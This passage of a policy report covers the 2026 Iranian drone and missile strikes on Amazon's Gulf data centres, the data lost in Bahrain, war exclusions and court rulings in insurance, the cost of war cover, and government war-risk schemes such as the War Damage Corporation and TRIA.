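# Protecting data centres from armed attack: state war-risk insurance, intelligence sharing and deterrence

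## The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres and the three proposals that followed

A data centre is a building full of computers that store information and run software, usually for people elsewhere. Many banks, government departments and armies that once kept such computers on their own premises now rent computing power from hyperscale operators, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres. This arrangement, called cloud computing, concentrates the daily work of thousands of organisations in a fairly small number of buildings, and in a war somebody has to protect those buildings or bear the loss if they are destroyed.

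On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Military action had never before disrupted a major American technology company's data centre, according to Bensinger's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS' Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*. Specialists call this a kinetic attack, meaning one that uses physical force rather than hacking. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, then proposed that the US government deter such attacks, share more intelligence with the companies, and consider acting as their backup insurer.

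### How a cloud service survives the loss of a building

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area. In March 2026 it had 39 regions, including three in the Middle East (in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel). Each region has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with separate power and networks, so that zones should fail independently. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan 2026), a report for the Associated Press, a region's zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, and very fast links connect them.

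A bank that runs its payments system in the UAE region can keep copies of the system running in two or three zones and write every transaction to more than one of them. The zones are close enough for a signal to travel between them in about a millisecond, so the copies stay synchronised. If a fire cuts the power in one zone, another already holds the records and takes over the traffic, and the bank's customers may notice nothing. Data centres within a zone can also take over from each other. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon had generally arranged its services so that losing a single data centre would matter little, and that data centres take over work from each other every day to balance the load. If several go down together, however, those left may not have the capacity to carry all the work.

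Protection against the loss of a whole region falls largely to the customer. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, notes that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. A bank that relied on two zones in the UAE and kept nothing in Europe or Asia was prepared for a power cut but not for a war. The buildings themselves also offered little protection against attack, because AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are there to keep out intruders.

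### The strikes, March to July 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The first hit on AWS came the next day, at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time. "Objects" struck a data centre in the UAE zone mec1-az2, "creating sparks and fire", according to an AWS notice reproduced by the technology news site 404 Media. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, while it fought the blaze. Customers also reported outages in a second UAE zone, mec1-az3.

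AWS first mentioned drones on the afternoon of 2 March, Pacific time. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) quotes the new notice, in which the company said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the structures and interrupted the power supply, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage in some places. A drone can therefore put servers out of use without reaching them or, as in Bahrain, without hitting the building.

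These strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. According to TeleGeography, the standard recovery plans failed because they assume that the other zones keep running. The services that failed included EC2, which rents out virtual computers, the file store S3, the databases DynamoDB and RDS, and Lambda, which runs pieces of code on demand. Other companies build their products on these services, so the failure spread to banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Chan found only limited disruption outside the Gulf, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions and, as Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported, warned that recovery would be "prolonged".

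Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The general claim of support has some basis, since Amazon is one of four companies with a Pentagon contract for cloud services in military operations. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, found no public information on whether any military used these particular sites. Such use would also bear on whether they were lawful targets.

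On 11 March a strike in Tehran hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard and the Iranian army, and interrupted their pay. The same day a Guard-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Harding's CSIS commentary, *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, breaks the list down by company: six IBM sites, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), carrying an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, identifies the outlet as the Tasnim news agency and says the targets included the companies' offices, so not all were data centres.

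Later events are harder to establish because Amazon confirmed disruptions but seldom confirmed strikes. On Monday 23 March it told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again, but did not immediately answer when asked whether a drone had hit the site or landed nearby. By 2 April, according to DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that an Iranian attack damaged Amazon's cloud infrastructure in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A day earlier, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, the Revolutionary Guard had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

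Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, says the Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The timing fits the attack reported on 2 April, though Amazon has not attributed the loss to it. On 30 April the company said damage had left its Bahrain and UAE regions unable to support customers' applications. It suspended billing in both and expected repairs to take several months, as Tanna reported for Reuters.

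Three more strikes followed in July, all in Bahrain. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit that logs incidents in wars, recorded hits on a site at Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another at Zallaq on 24 July. ICT Business, which gives these dates, adds that the Askar site houses AWS equipment but that Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs it. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody could verify the claim that day. Bloomberg News then examined European Space Agency satellite images. They showed damage at both sites but were too coarse to show how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, a summary of the Bloomberg report.

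The July strikes very probably happened, but the only source for the word "destroyed" is the attacker. The region had been down since the spring, so the strikes cut off no service that customers still had, and BTW Media found no notice of further damage on the AWS status page. The strikes may have turned a slow repair into a permanent loss. At the end of April Amazon was still saying that repairs would take months, and by September it had given up on recovering the Bahrain data. It has not said how much of that change, if any, was due to the July strikes.

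### What Amazon could not restore

In two updates on 15 September 2026, AWS said it could not restore any of the resources and data that existed only in its Bahrain region. It said the damage there had spread across several availability zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. In the UAE, customers permanently lost only what they had stored solely in mec1-az2, the zone that caught fire on the first day. Markovic reported that work continued on the other two UAE zones and on the infrastructure all three share.

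Amazon has not disclosed how much data was lost or whose it was. Most customers had already moved to other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. Those who had neither moved nor kept a copy elsewhere lost their data. In its Bahrain update, quoted in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS said it had "exhausted every option". The company opened the Bahrain region in 2019 and the UAE region in 2022, so some of these customers may have had years of records there.

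AWS has been more definite about rebuilding in the UAE than in Bahrain. It said in September that it was replacing the damaged UAE infrastructure and would report on the restoration of services "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised customers long-term support and a further update in early 2027, but did not commit to a reopening date.

Any new building would go up in a region where fighting continues. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June that was supposed to end the war, but the strikes on Askar and Zallaq followed in July. As of 7 December 2026, talks were stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, and British maritime authorities had logged six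 tanker incidents in three days and classed five as attacks.

### Harding's three proposals

In an early commentary that covers events up to 11 March, Harding describes the damage to the AWS sites as moderate and the disruption as extensive. Harding draws on the example of Ukraine, where Microsoft engineers helped fend off Russian cyberattacks, ministries used Palantir's software and the army communicated through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Harding concludes that modern armies depend on technology companies, that enemies will therefore attack those companies whether or not the law allows it, and that the companies cannot defend themselves alone. They have security departments and intelligence analysts, but no air defences and no intelligence community with a budget of $80 billion. Harding thinks that without help they may reconsider how much risk to accept and whether to keep supporting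 customers and soldiers in dangerous places.

Harding was reassured by how easily cloud data can be moved. Most AWS customers did move theirs, but the September updates show what happened to those who didn't. The premise that technology companies are now on the front line is also very close to the reason the Revolutionary Guard gave for attacking Amazon. A government that uses this premise to justify protecting the companies makes it easier for an enemy to present them as part of the war effort.

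The first proposal in the CSIS commentary is deterrence. Under it, the US government would state as clear policy that it will regard an attack on the assets of critical US companies as an attack on the United States. It would not need to name the companies, because some ambiguity would spread the protection widely without "tying the U.S. government's hands". The first time anyone tested the policy, it would respond with "decisive force". These last two recommendations conflict, because a commitment to respond decisively to the first test would limit the government's options when it might most want to keep them open.

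Iran is a difficult test case for such a threat. When its drones hit the UAE sites, the United States had been bombing the country for a day and the opening strikes had killed its supreme leader. The July attacks came during another run of American air strikes. It is hard to see what one more reason for retaliation would have added. The proposal needs to show either that the threat would deter an enemy already at war with the United States or that it is aimed at states that are not. It also needs to define what counts as a company's asset, since the drone in Bahrain on 1 March landed beside an AWS facility and a Bahraini company runs the building at Askar.

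Harding's second proposal is that the government "open the taps" on intelligence. Many of the companies employ people with security clearances, yet they report that the intelligence they receive is thin, inconsistent or late. Harding wants the companies to have priority access, though the commentary gives no example of a warning that came too late. With better warning, an operator could send staff home, shift work to another region and press customers to copy their data, all of which take time. After 1 March the danger in the Gulf was hardly secret, since Iran published its targets and AWS was already urging customers to leave. Secret intelligence would have been most useful in the weeks before the first strike, but it is not publicly known whether the US government had any about these sites.

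The insurance proposal is by far the most tentative of the three. Harding asks the government to "evaluate the insurance landscape" for these companies and says that, if there is a gap in payouts for acts of war, the government "could consider" serving as a backup insurer to help keep operations going. The commentary does not estimate the gap, price the cover or specify how much of a loss the companies would bear themselves.

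Whether a gap exists depends on the wording of the policies, particularly on war. Even if there is one, a company in Amazon's position may not need the state to fill it. Haranas puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, most of it for new infrastructure, and the company told its Gulf customers in September that it meant to stay. Smaller operators and their lenders may need state help more. Insurance would pay for new buildings and machines, and perhaps for lost income, but it could not have restored the data lost in Bahrain. A scheme meant to keep operations going would therefore also have to cover backups.

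## Which attacks an insurance policy covers

The gap in payouts that Harding asks the government to look for depends first on what companies' policies exclude. Data centre owners normally buy an all-risks property policy, which pays for physical damage from any cause it does not exclude. Nearly all such policies exclude war, so owners who want war cover have to buy it separately from specialist insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London. Which policy pays therefore often depends on whether an attack counts as war, and courts have disagreed about that.

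### War, terrorism and sabotage in policy wordings

A war exclusion removes cover for losses caused by war or similar hostile acts. The law firm briefing *War risks exclusions and causation* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reproduces a typical one from the policy on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. It excludes any loss that results "directly or indirectly" from a war, and it applies "whether war be declared or not". It also applies to invasion, acts of foreign enemies, hostilities, civil war, rebellion, revolution, insurrection and military or usurped power, and to property that a government confiscates, nationalises, requisitions or orders destroyed.

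Because the list is so long, a policyholder gains little by arguing that an invasion or an insurrection was not a war. The words "directly or indirectly" also extend the exclusion to losses that the explosion did not cause directly. Firefighters' water ruined equipment in the Amazon buildings on 1 March, and that loss was as much a consequence of the war as the hole in the roof.

Policies define terrorism by its motive. LMA3030, a form in wide use at Lloyd's, defines terrorism as an act, including the use of force or violence, that a person or group commits for political, religious or ideological purposes, whether alone or for an organisation. It defines sabotage as a subversive act committed for the same kinds of purpose. An employee who wrecks servers in a dispute over pay has committed neither, and insurers call that malicious damage. The form excludes war and the hostile acts of governments,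 so in the Gulf a standalone terrorism policy would cover damage from a bomb that a militant cell planted in a data centre but not from a missile that the Revolutionary Guard fired at it.

Terrorism cover is one type of political violence insurance. Brokers sell this insurance in steps, starting with terrorism and sabotage, then adding riot, strikes and malicious damage, then insurrection and coups, and finally war and civil war. A company can stop at any step, so one with "political violence cover" may not be insured against a missile strike. Only the full version includes war, and even that has limits. Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* (2026) describes an English case about a warehouse in Afghanistan that the Taliban seized in 2021. The political violence policy covered physical damage but excluded seizure, so the claim failed. A data centre operator's claim could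 fail for the same reason if an invader seized its site undamaged.

### How courts have read the exclusion

American courts have tended to read war exclusions narrowly. The leading case began in September 1970, when two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan American Boeing 747 after it left Amsterdam. They had it flown to Beirut and then Cairo, where they blew it up on the ground after everyone had got out. The airline's all-risks insurers, led in the litigation by Aetna, refused to pay, citing exclusions for war, insurrection, riot and usurped power.

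In *Pan American v. Aetna* (1974), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the insurers. It held that war, for insurance purposes, meant fighting between governments or bodies that at least functioned as governments. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which had hijacked the plane, was neither. The court also required the insurers to prove that an exclusion applied. Because they had written the clauses and could have explicitly excluded political hijackings, it resolved any ambiguity against them.

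In *Merck v. Ace*, the New Jersey courts applied similar reasoning to a cyberattack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which American and British authorities attributed to Russia, disabled computers at the pharmaceutical company Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its all-risks property policy, which excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in a time of peace or war". The courts refused to apply the exclusion, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). They read the policy as a reasonable policyholder would, and held that Merck was entitled to expect the exclusion to concern traditional forms of warfare. An appeals court upheld the result in 2023, and the remaining insurers later settled. The law firm thinks an English court might well have decided otherwise.

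Neither decision is much help to the owner of a bombed building. Merck won because malware is unlike traditional warfare, but an attack by an explosive drone closely resembles it. The other decision is little help after an attack by the Revolutionary Guard, which is an armed force of a recognised government.

When Washington avoids the word "war", policyholders can also argue that there was no war. The phrase "whether war be declared or not" rules out the argument that Congress made no declaration, but some policies lack it, and even where it appears somebody has to decide whether a war existed. Courts disagreed about when the war began in life insurance cases over deaths at Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked on 7 December 1941 and Congress declared war the next day. In 1944 Idaho's supreme court made an insurer pay for a sailor killed in the attack, holding that there was no war until Congress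 declared it. In 1946 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a battleship captain killed the same morning, and held that the war had begun with the bombing.

English courts treat the government's label for the fighting as relevant but not decisive. Under *Spinney's v Royal Insurance* (1980), a case about looted shops in Beirut, the court looks for opposing sides, considers their aims and methods, and weighs the scale of the fighting and its effect on ordinary life. Following the official label has the advantage that it is public and certain, and an insurer who wants a wider exclusion can write one. However, governments choose their words for reasons unrelated to insurance, such as avoiding a vote in the legislature, while an insurer's losses depend on what the armed forces do.

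By those tests the conflict with Iran was a war from its first day. A policyholder would also struggle to use official language to argue otherwise, since President Trump told CBS News on 9 March that "the war" was "very complete, pretty much", as Dyson (2026) reported for S&P Global. The label would matter more after a smaller exchange, such as one American air strike and one retaliatory salvo. A clause like Merck's avoids the problem because it excludes warlike action "in a time of peace or war".

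### Four attacks

#### The Gulf strikes

The strikes of March 2026 are the easiest to classify. Two states were exchanging fire, an organ of one of them claimed the attack, and the damage was physical. An all-risks policy with an ordinary war exclusion would not pay, nor would a standalone terrorism policy. Full political violence cover would pay for the damage up to its limit. Dyson likewise expected Gulf property claims to fall on political violence and "war on land" policies. The damage from the near miss in Bahrain would also be covered, provided the policy covers war damage generally and doesn't require a direct hit.

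The July strikes on Askar and Zallaq are slightly less simple because they came after the June memorandum. Under English law, "hostilities" in an exclusion refers to operations in an existing war, so an owner could argue that the war had ended and these were isolated acts. The argument would probably fail because American air strikes were going on at the same time, but it would be worth making if a large claim depended on it.

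#### A drone from a deniable proxy

Suppose a drone sets fire to a data centre and nobody can show who sent it. A militia and the state it has ties to both deny involvement. The closest precedent is the insurance dispute over the explosions that ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines in the Baltic Sea on 26 September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The pipelines' operator claimed about €579 million from its insurers, who relied on the war exclusion quoted above.

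Experts for both sides agreed that the likely culprits were Russia, the United States and Ukraine, or Ukrainians acting without their government, but disagreed about which was the most likely. In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026) the judge, Dame Clare Moulder, assumed in turn that each suspect was guilty and considered whether the war would then have been a cause of the sabotage, without deciding who was responsible. Ukraine would have been attacking a source of revenue for the invasion. Russia would have been putting pressure on Germany and Europe over their support for Ukraine, and American motives would have arisen from the same wartime politics, according to 7KBW's *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd’s Insurance Company S.A. and Arch Insurance*, a barristers' summary. She found that the war would have been a cause in every case, so the exclusion applied and the insurers did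 not have to prove who did it.

The test of cause also favoured the insurers. The war did not have to be the main cause, only a contributing one that the court could identify. Moulder drew on older cases that show how broadly this test can apply. In 1922 a fire destroyed insured tobacco warehouses in Smyrna three days after Turkish troops had retaken the city without resistance. The insurer did not have to pay, because the disorder that followed the occupation had contributed to the fire. By contrast, an exclusion for losses "occasioned by hostilities" did not apply to a burglary during a First World War air raid, but that clause lacked the words "directly or indirectly".

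The pipeline operator argued that its property was civilian, that it was far from the fighting, and that the quarrel behind the attack was much older than the war. The judge found none of these arguments sufficient. The owner of a data centre in a neutral Gulf state would make the same arguments, though a higher court could still disagree with this first-instance ruling.

This reasoning works only where there is a war and every plausible culprit had a motive connected with it. If an unmarked drone hit a data centre in Ireland in peacetime, the insurer could not cite a war. It could rely on the part of the clause about destruction on a government's orders, but it would then have to prove which government gave them. American law is even less favourable to insurers. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Hamas rocket fire, which had driven a television production out of Jerusalem, was not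 war in the insurance sense because Hamas was not a sovereign government. Many American exclusions extend to a government's agents, but the insurer must show that the group was acting as an agent. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) warns of the same dispute over cyberattacks, where insurers may allege state sponsorship that they cannot prove.

If an owner buys property cover from one insurer and terrorism cover from another, both could refuse to pay for an attack. The property insurer could call it terrorism, if its policy excludes that, and the terrorism insurer could call it war. According to Reinsurance News, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS finds terrorism, sabotage and war increasingly hard to tell apart and expects more disputes as a result. A full political violence policy avoids most of these disputes because the same insurer covers all three. That is a good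 reason to buy one even where open war seems unlikely.

#### The plot against an Amazon data centre in Virginia

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. He hoped to take down much of the internet and provoke those in power into a reaction that would turn Americans against them. An undercover agent supplied the explosive devices, which were inert. A court sentenced Pendley to ten years in prison.

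If the bomb had worked, insurers would have had no serious argument for applying the war exclusion, because the bomber was one man with no army or government behind him. His attack would have met the definition of terrorism, which requires only a person, an act and a political purpose. Amazon could have claimed under a terrorism policy, or under its ordinary property policy if that did not exclude terrorism. In the United States, a federal programme supports insurers that sell terrorism cover.

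The foiled plot destroyed nothing, so there was no damage to claim for, but a credible warning could still have been expensive. An operator that evacuates a building and shuts it down for three days while police search it loses business even though every server still works, and property insurance covers such losses poorly.

#### An outage with no physical damage

Business interruption cover replaces income lost while a company cannot operate. Under a property policy, it normally applies only if physical damage to the insured site caused the stoppage. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reported that data centre outages seldom meet this condition, and that three financial regulators had addressed the problem without settling who pays. Simmons & Simmons expect claims for damaged property under political violence policies to be fairly straightforward,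 but claims for interruption without damage to be much less so.

Two extensions help to some degree. Service interruption cover applies when a utility such as electricity fails. Contingent business interruption cover applies to damage at a supplier or other business the insured company depends on. McGuireWoods' *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends both to data centre owners, because unreliable power can force a facility to stop even if its building is undamaged. Disputes arise over which suppliers count and how direct the connection must be.

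Neither extension overrides the war exclusion. If a drone hits a power station and the grid fails, the supplier has suffered physical damage, but the outage is an indirect consequence of war. A contingent claim would therefore probably fail, although it would succeed after an accidental fire at the same power station. If the authorities order everyone out, there is no damage anywhere. McGuireWoods, which acts for policyholders, suggests arguing that equipment that cannot function has suffered "physical loss or damage", though it concedes that the outcome depends on the policy wording and the governing law.

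An attack on a data centre leaves a cloud customer's own offices intact, so a bank in Dubai that lost its payments system on 1 March had no property damage to show its insurer. It might have claimed on its cyber policy instead, since some cyber policies cover failures at a technology supplier. But cyber policies generally exclude wars between states, according to an S&P Global Ratings analysis published by Carrier Management (2026). Since March 2023 Lloyd's has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war, unless a separate clause already does so. The bank probably would not have been paid under either policy.

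### Who pays when the policy does not

The operator bears the first part of an excluded loss because it owns the servers and usually the building, and it loses the income from both. Some operators insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that the operator owns. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global Ratings expects hyperscale operators to keep covering much of their exposure this way. A captive spreads a loss over several years and can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but the operator ultimately pays for whatever loss the captive keeps.

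Many sites are shared, like the one at Askar. If a shared site is destroyed, the landlord loses the building, the tenant loses its machines, and the lease determines whether the tenant still owes rent. A borrower still owes its lender after its data centre burns down, but a company set up to own one building may have nothing left to pay with. The lender can then recover only what the remains of the site are worth, unless a parent company guaranteed the loan or a tenant must keep paying rent. Loan agreements therefore usually require insurance, and borrowers required to insure against war will find it hard to comply when insurers stop selling that cover.

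Cloud customers have the weakest claim to compensation. AWS's standard service agreements give them credits against future bills when a service fails, except when the cause is outside the company's reasonable control. The agreements provide no compensation for lost sales or records that can't be replaced.

Those credits seem to account for the best-known figure for Amazon's losses, $150 million. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* attributes the sum to customer credits and cites Forbes, not an Amazon filing. Credits reduce what customers pay, and Amazon's accounts would treat destroyed buildings and servers as a separate loss. The same article cites an estimate from the property firm JLL that construction costs about $12 million per megawatt of capacity, excluding equipment. At that rate, $150 million would pay for an empty building with about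 12.5 megawatts of capacity, which is small for a hyperscale operator.

The $150 million figure also dates from the spring, so it cannot include the July strikes or the abandonment of the Bahrain data in September. It covers at most a fraction of the time for which AWS has suspended billing, and is best read as an early, unconfirmed estimate of one part of the loss. If the contracts did excuse Amazon from paying credits after an act of war, Amazon gave some of that money voluntarily to keep customers.

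Moneywise adds that insurance did not cover the damage, citing a remark by Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher that policies typically exclude war. This is true of ordinary property policies, but Amazon may have bought war cover as well.

### What war cover costs and how much is on sale

The price of war cover in the Gulf rose about twentyfold in a month, according to figures from Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). A policy paying up to $100 million for damage from war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the fighting and $5 million at the start of April. At the April price, an insurer collects 5% of the maximum payout each year, so it would break even, before expenses, if it paid out the full amount once every 20 years on average.

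Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) attributes a second, higher estimate to S&P Global Ratings: 6% to 8% of property value for Gulf real estate, up from well below 1% in peacetime. The figure reached Business Insurance through the Wall Street Journal and a news portal, and the S&P analysis that Carrier Management published the same day gives no price. The two estimates are close enough to support each other, but both date from five weeks into the war, and prices may have changed a good deal since.

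The amount of cover available fell even more sharply than the price rose. Before the war, according to Peiser, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of war cover for a single data centre. By April, Aon could probably arrange no more than $100 million. The owner of a $3 billion site could thus have gone from full cover to cover for about 3% of its value, and could not have bought the rest at any price. Few insurers sell this cover, so the market shrinks quickly when several pull back at once.

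Owners who had already bought cover were better off. Peiser estimated that insurers had about $50 billion of these policies in force in the Middle East at pre-war prices. Insurers of ships can raise their prices during a conflict, but a data centre's policy keeps the agreed premium until it expires. The shortage therefore affects new projects, renewals and companies that never bought war cover. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* suggests that the last group is large. Its industry sources expected state oil companies to have cover for their main sites, but many smaller fertiliser and chemical plants to have none.

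Insurers had reason to retreat, as Peiser put insured losses from four years of war in Ukraine at about $750 million and thought losses in the Gulf had already exceeded that. Local insurers will bear little of the Gulf loss because they pass nearly all their war risk to global reinsurers. According to S&P, those reinsurers began 2026 with strong capital. This suggests that the sellers could have afforded to offer more cover in April but were unwilling to sell it at a price most owners would pay.

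Data centres also face a shortage of ordinary property cover, which is a separate problem. The general market favoured buyers in early 2026. Lockton's *Data Centre Market Update* (2026) describes competitive prices and an influx of new insurers in Britain, the United States and Asia, and S&P thought data centres could bring the industry $10 billion in new premiums during the year, twice what the world's airlines and other aviation businesses pay. The shortage arises because single sites are so valuable. S&P expects the value at one location to reach $20 billion to $30 billion, whereas the largest bridges and tunnels need cover of $5 billion to $10 billion. Single insurers offer at most a few billion, so brokers have to assemble groups of them. Howden's *Data centre insurance* advertises limits of up to $5 billion. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant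 approach needed* (2026) reports that the broker Willis said in July that the whole world market could provide up to $15 billion for one large project.

Insurance of $15 billion would cover three quarters of a $20 billion campus and half of a $30 billion one. This is consistent with the estimate in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. The uninsured part is exposed to fire, flood and breakdown as well as attack, and most of it is in places where there is no war. A government promise to pay for war losses would not help an operator in Texas that could not insure the last $10 billion of its campus against fire. In the Gulf, by contrast, an owner could insure a building of ordinary size against fire but could find scarcely any war cover.

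Willis also thinks that many companies buy more property cover than their real exposure requires. This makes sense for accidents, because a fire in one hall of a well-designed campus should not reach the others. An owner may sensibly insure against the worst plausible fire instead of insuring the value of the whole site. But an attacker can target several buildings in one night and return the next week, as happened in Bahrain, so a war limit based on that fire will probably be too low. In September, *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reported Howden research which found that war is among the exposures clustering in ways that individual insurance programmes miss.

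## Government war-risk insurance schemes and their results

When private insurers have stopped covering war or terrorism, governments have often taken their place. How much a state scheme helps the owner of a bombed building depends mainly on who pays first and where the money comes from, and schemes differ widely on both.

### Four forms of state cover

Suppose a missile destroys a data centre worth $1 billion. Under direct insurance, the owner claims on a policy bought from a government body. The state sets the premium, checks the claim and bears the loss, much as an ordinary insurer would.

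Most state backstops take the form of reinsurance. The owner deals only with a private insurer, which pays the claim, bears the first part of the loss (the retention) and collects an agreed share of the rest from the government. Because some of its own money is at stake, the insurer has a reason to inspect buildings and question inflated claims.

A state loan or guarantee mainly changes when the owner has to pay. The state may lend the owner money to rebuild, or promise to repay a bank's loan if the owner cannot. The guarantee protects the bank, but the owner has still lost the building, and the state can usually pursue the owner for whatever it paid.

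Under tax-funded compensation, owners need no insurance policy and pay no premium. A legislature provides public money for war damage, and owners apply for it after an attack. Because they have no contract, they receive whatever the law allows at the time.

### The War Damage Corporation

The United States government insured property directly against war damage in the Second World War. Within a week of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, set up a subsidiary to do this. According to Time magazine, it covered all property in the country and its possessions, free of charge.

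Congress soon decided that owners should pay for cover. A statute of March 1942 authorised the War Damage Corporation to insure against enemy attack, in return for a premium, from no later than 1 July (*Matson Nav. Co. v. War Damage Corp*, 1947). The Corporation set the premiums and exclusions, subject to approval by the Secretary of Commerce. Private fire insurers sold the policies as its agents, but the government carried nearly all the risk.

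In its first year and a half the Corporation collected $219 million in premiums and paid $4,571 in claims, Time reported. It was still examining another $88,000 of claims, mostly from Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The low payout doesn't prove the premiums were too high, because nobody in 1942 could be sure that enemy bombers would never reach Seattle or Los Angeles. But the Corporation's finances depended on selling cover across a continent that the enemy hardly attacked. A scheme that insured only buildings within range of Iranian drones would have no such low-risk customers.

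The heavy losses were in the Pacific territories, where the free cover had applied. Soon after the liberation of the Philippines, then still an American possession, *Time* reported that payments under that cover totalled $327,000 and that Guam's claims might add four or five million dollars. Filipino owners had already claimed $115 million, probably less than half of what was to come. According to the *Short history of industry and trade in the Philippines*, a mission the Corporation sent to the islands in March 1945 estimated losses of around $800 million across 750,000 claims.

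Congress used tax money to compensate owners for these losses. An Act of April 1946 created a commission to judge and pay claims for war damage in the Philippines, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Philippine War Damage Commission*. The Philippine Star's *Private sector 1946-1950* (2019) reports that owners submitted 1.25 million claims totalling $1,225 million, but Congress had appropriated only $400 million. Nearly a million of the claims were for $500 or less, and only 320 exceeded $250,000. The commission worked fast, but it paid only 52% of the amount on large claims. A factory owner in Manila therefore recovered about half of a loss, whereas an insured owner in California could have sued for the full insured sum.

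### Israel's compensation fund

Under a 1961 law, Israel has a permanent fund, run by the Israel Tax Authority, that pays for physical damage to property in the country from war or hostile acts. Homes, offices and factories are covered without a policy, and no private insurer pays before the fund does. Households can buy extra cover from the state for valuable contents. The fund's money comes largely from real estate taxes, so an owner's contribution doesn't depend on how exposed the building is.

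Israel's rules on compensation for lost income are narrower than those for physical damage. They mainly protect businesses in designated border communities, though in major wars the government has issued special regulations to extend help to others. A factory in Tel Aviv can therefore count on compensation for damage to its building, but not always for orders lost before the building is repaired.

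The fund has paid claims through several wars. In June 2025, when Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities, owners filed tens of thousands of claims within two weeks. The law and the system for assessing damage already existed, so they didn't have to wait, as owners in the Philippines had, for the legislature to decide whether to help them. If an Iranian missile destroyed a building in Amazon's Israeli region, the company could probably claim the cost from the Israeli state in the same way.

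### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

#### How the loss moves from insurer to government

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers normally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in current dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Reinsurers decided that they could not price the risk and largely stopped covering terrorism. Insurers that had lost their reinsurance then tried to do the same. By early 2002, 45 states had approved standard policy wordings that excluded terrorism (Webel, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, 2022).

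Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which created a federal reinsurance programme. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. Insurers set the price, within limits that state regulators impose, and pay the government nothing in advance for its reinsurance.

The statute, which the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets out as amended, puts several conditions on federal payments:

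- The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The attack must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses, and no court can review the decision.
- Certified attacks must cost the insurance industry more than $200 million in the calendar year.
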